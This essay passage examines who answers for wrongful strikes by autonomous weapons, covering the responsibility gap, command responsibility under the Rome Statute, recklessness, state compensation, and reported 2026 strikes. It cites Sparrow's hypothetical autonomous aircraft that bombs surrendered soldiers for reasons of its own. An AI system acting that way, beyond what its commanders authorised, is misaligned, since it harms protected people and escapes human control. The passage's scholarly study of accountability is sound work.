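Suppose the commander, the operator and the engineers all did what the law required, and the aircraft still destroyed an ambulance. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it may be unfair to blame anyone. In his view, people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it does. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine usually can, but a machine that learns from experience changes its own rules after leaving the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

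In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed a column of enemy soldiers who had clearly surrendered. The aircraft would have its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be a burden. Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the aircraft could choose unexpected targets, and that the more autonomous it is, the less they control it. The commander didn't choose the target either, and punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compared the machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for an officer to control fully but can't bear full responsibility. Since he thought a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, he concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

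The argument fits Sparrow's imagined aircraft better than the ones near the bridge, which don't have reasons of their own. If one of these burns an ambulance, the cause is likely to be something people could have found, such as a test set with no muddy red crosses. There is still a gap in responsibility when nobody could reasonably have found the fault. Human soldiers and ordinary machines also cause accidents for which nobody is to blame, so critics of autonomous weapons need to show that these weapons would make such accidents more common or worse.

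### Replies that name the commander, the designers or the state

The commander is the most obvious person to answer for the strike. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, lists responsibility, authority and accountability as things that come with command. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior person could also agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever the machine does, as a condition of being allowed to use it. Somebody would then always answer for an error. But people can agree to take the blame for an error without being guilty of it. On Devitt's account, people deserve blame only if they could reasonably have foreseen the outcome. A commander whom nobody told about the muddy crosses may not meet that condition, even after agreeing to take the blame.

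In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared autonomous weapons with other engineered products. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a certain load, and the public accepts a small risk that it will fail. Suppose a regulator allows one wrongful strike in 1,000. The manufacturer is to blame if the weapon makes ten, but nobody is to blame if it makes only one, unless the regulator set the limit carelessly. Under this scheme, investigators know whom to examine. However, people who drive over a bridge usually live in the country that regulates it, whereas people in an ambulance struck by mistake had no say in the limit.

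American law makes it hard to sue the designers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from lawsuits over design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker had warned the government of dangers that only the maker knew about. The last condition still gives companies some reason to disclose faults. Families of people who died on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Vincennes's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court rejected their claims because they arose from combat in wartime.

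States are easier to hold responsible than individuals because nobody has to prove that a particular person was guilty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a war is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the airliner's Iranian victims, without admitting liability. Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody acted with criminal intent. Payment helps the families and gives governments a financial reason to test their weapons more, but the sums are small compared with the cost of a war, and paying them doesn't remove a careless commander from his post.

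### Command responsibility

Criminal law has a doctrine for commanders who didn't carry out a crime themselves. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his or her effective command and control if three conditions hold:

- The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.
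- The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing the crimes or about to commit them.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes, or to report them to the authorities.

The doctrine has older roots in Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, on which The Cove relies for its proposals about AI targeting.

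Command responsibility doesn't fit an autonomous aircraft because the doctrine requires someone other than the commander to have committed a crime. The International Criminal Court tries only natural persons, and the crimes in its statute generally require intent and knowledge. An aircraft that misidentifies an ambulance as an armoured vehicle has neither, so it has committed no crime that the commander could have failed to prevent. The duty to punish doesn't fit either, because an army can repair or scrap the aircraft but can't put it on trial.

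Article 28 can still apply to people who use the machine. Suppose the operator knows that the software can't recognise ambulances at night and releases the aircraft in order to hit them, while the commander ignores reports of this. The operator has used the aircraft to commit a crime, and the commander may be responsible for failing to stop the operator. Responsibility is less clear when everyone involved acted innocently. Just Security questions whether the commander who approved an attack on a tank formation would be responsible if the swarm arrived after the tanks had scattered and its attack then broke the law of war.

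The law also requires commanders to do only what is within their power. In 2018 the court's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese politician and militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges hadn't properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate his troops in another country. A commander with a dead radio could make a similar argument about the twelve minutes, but not about the order given before them.

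### Direct liability and recklessness

Prosecutors could instead charge the commander directly. A commander who releases the aircraft in order to hit ambulances is as guilty as one who orders soldiers to do it. The harder case is a commander who doesn't want to hit ambulances but knows it might happen.

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, knowing that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events is enough. The International Criminal Court has generally not accepted recklessness, which means going ahead while knowing that the consequence might occur. However, in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a reckless attack on civilians could count as a wilful one. The outcome could therefore depend on which court tried the commander.

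The distinction between risk and knowledge is harder to draw when the software is used many times. Suppose the commander knows that it mislabels one ambulance in 20 as armour. If the aircraft meet two ambulances, the chance of at least one error is about 10 per cent, which is a risk. If they meet 100 over a campaign, the chance is 99.4 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), and the commander is close to knowing that an error will happen. A defence lawyer would answer that no single order made an error likely, and that expecting mistakes isn't the same as directing attacks at ambulances. The senior officer who approved the software for the whole campaign would find that defence harder to make than the commander near the bridge would.

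An American attack in Afghanistan suggests that unintended harm usually leads to discipline rather than criminal charges. On 3 October 2015 a crewed gunship fired on a hospital that Médecins Sans Frontières ran in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The crew had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites, and an electronics failure cut off the aircraft's video and messages. The charity telephoned American officers during the attack, but they took 17 minutes to understand what was happening, and by then the gunship had stopped firing. The army's inquiry found violations of the law of war and led to discipline for 16 people, but no criminal charges. Central Command explained that the term "war crime" usually applies to intentional acts. Médecins Sans Frontières takes a stricter view in its guide to humanitarian law, where it says that a commander must take precautions in all cases and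 that an attack with indiscriminate or disproportionate effects may amount to a war crime.

The error at Kunduz was not caught in time, even though there was a human crew, a commander and a telephone. This suggests that keeping people close to an attack does not guarantee that somebody will cancel it in time. But investigators could interview the crew and discipline the people who had skipped the briefing.

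### The attacks of 2026

No court appears to have convicted anyone over a target that an autonomous weapon chose. Two attacks in 2026 came close to raising the question.

On 6 July a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage. They found an Nvidia computer and software. People had directed the drone towards the petrol station, but the software appeared to have selected the target visually, and that target was probably the propane tanks. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the drone seemed to have no antenna for contacting an operator, so Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it was fully autonomous.

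Both accounts can be true if the Russians set the destination before launch, in which case a person made the most important decision. The legality of the strike would then depend on why that person thought a petrol station was a military objective, which it could be if soldiers were refuelling there, and on what they had done to check for civilians. It would depend much less on whether the software chose a tank or a pump. Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court in 2025, so the court's prosecutors could examine the strike, but they couldn't recover the Russian order from the wreckage.

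The order for the strike on the school in Minab exists in American files. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. If so, a person approved the school as a target and had a duty under customary law to verify it. Someone who knowingly bypassed a warning about old data would be far more exposed to a charge of recklessness than someone who never saw it. Outsiders still can't tell whether the person who approved the school had seen such a warning.

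### Records an investigator would need

Aviv Bar Zohar, who spoke about the legality of autonomous drones at the UVID Dronetech conference in 2026, says an investigation has to reconstruct the last meaningful human decision, the actions the weapon had permission to take, and what it did. Near the bridge, an investigation would need at least the following records.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
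|---|---|
| The commander's own words, and the read-back the commander accepted | Whether the order protected ambulances on the move |
| The mission specification and every later change to it | Whether the translation or a repair dropped a clause |
| The version, settings, test results and known faults of each program | Who knew about a weakness before the attack |
| Raw sensor data with accurate times | What was on the road |
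| A recording of the operator's screen | What the operator could have known, and how old the information was |
| The inputs of the operator and commander, including refusals, and any legal advice | Who decided what, and how long they took |
| Each aircraft's own log during the radio failure | Which permission it acted on |

The recording of the screen is easy to overlook. The Vincennes investigators had the ship's data, which showed that the airliner was climbing, but they couldn't establish exactly what the sailor who reported a descent had looked at. Storage is no longer a good reason to leave the recording out. Video at five megabits a second takes 18 gigabytes over eight hours, so a full night from all twelve aircraft would fit on one small drive. The record of a weapon that destroys itself on impact is harder to preserve, particularly if the weapon can't transmit because the link is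 down. Another aircraft would have to store a copy.

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa said that small changes in input can substantially change a statistical system's output, and that complex systems make it hard to work out afterwards how a recommendation was produced (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). An investigator would therefore need the exact inputs and the same version of the model to run it again.

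People can also make records while they decide. An article in The Cove describes a scenario in which an Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's software, and a legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each item aloud. The legal officer would ask five questions, ending with what the commander would want to know if there were ten more seconds. The answer would show an investigator what the commander had doubts about. But this routine takes up some of the time it is meant to protect, and a tired commander could learn to acknowledge each item without thinking.

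Records are of little use if nobody studies them. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost or reassigned staff, that funding had ended for a platform to manage data on such harm, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the same hearing that the American military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful attacks on civilians.
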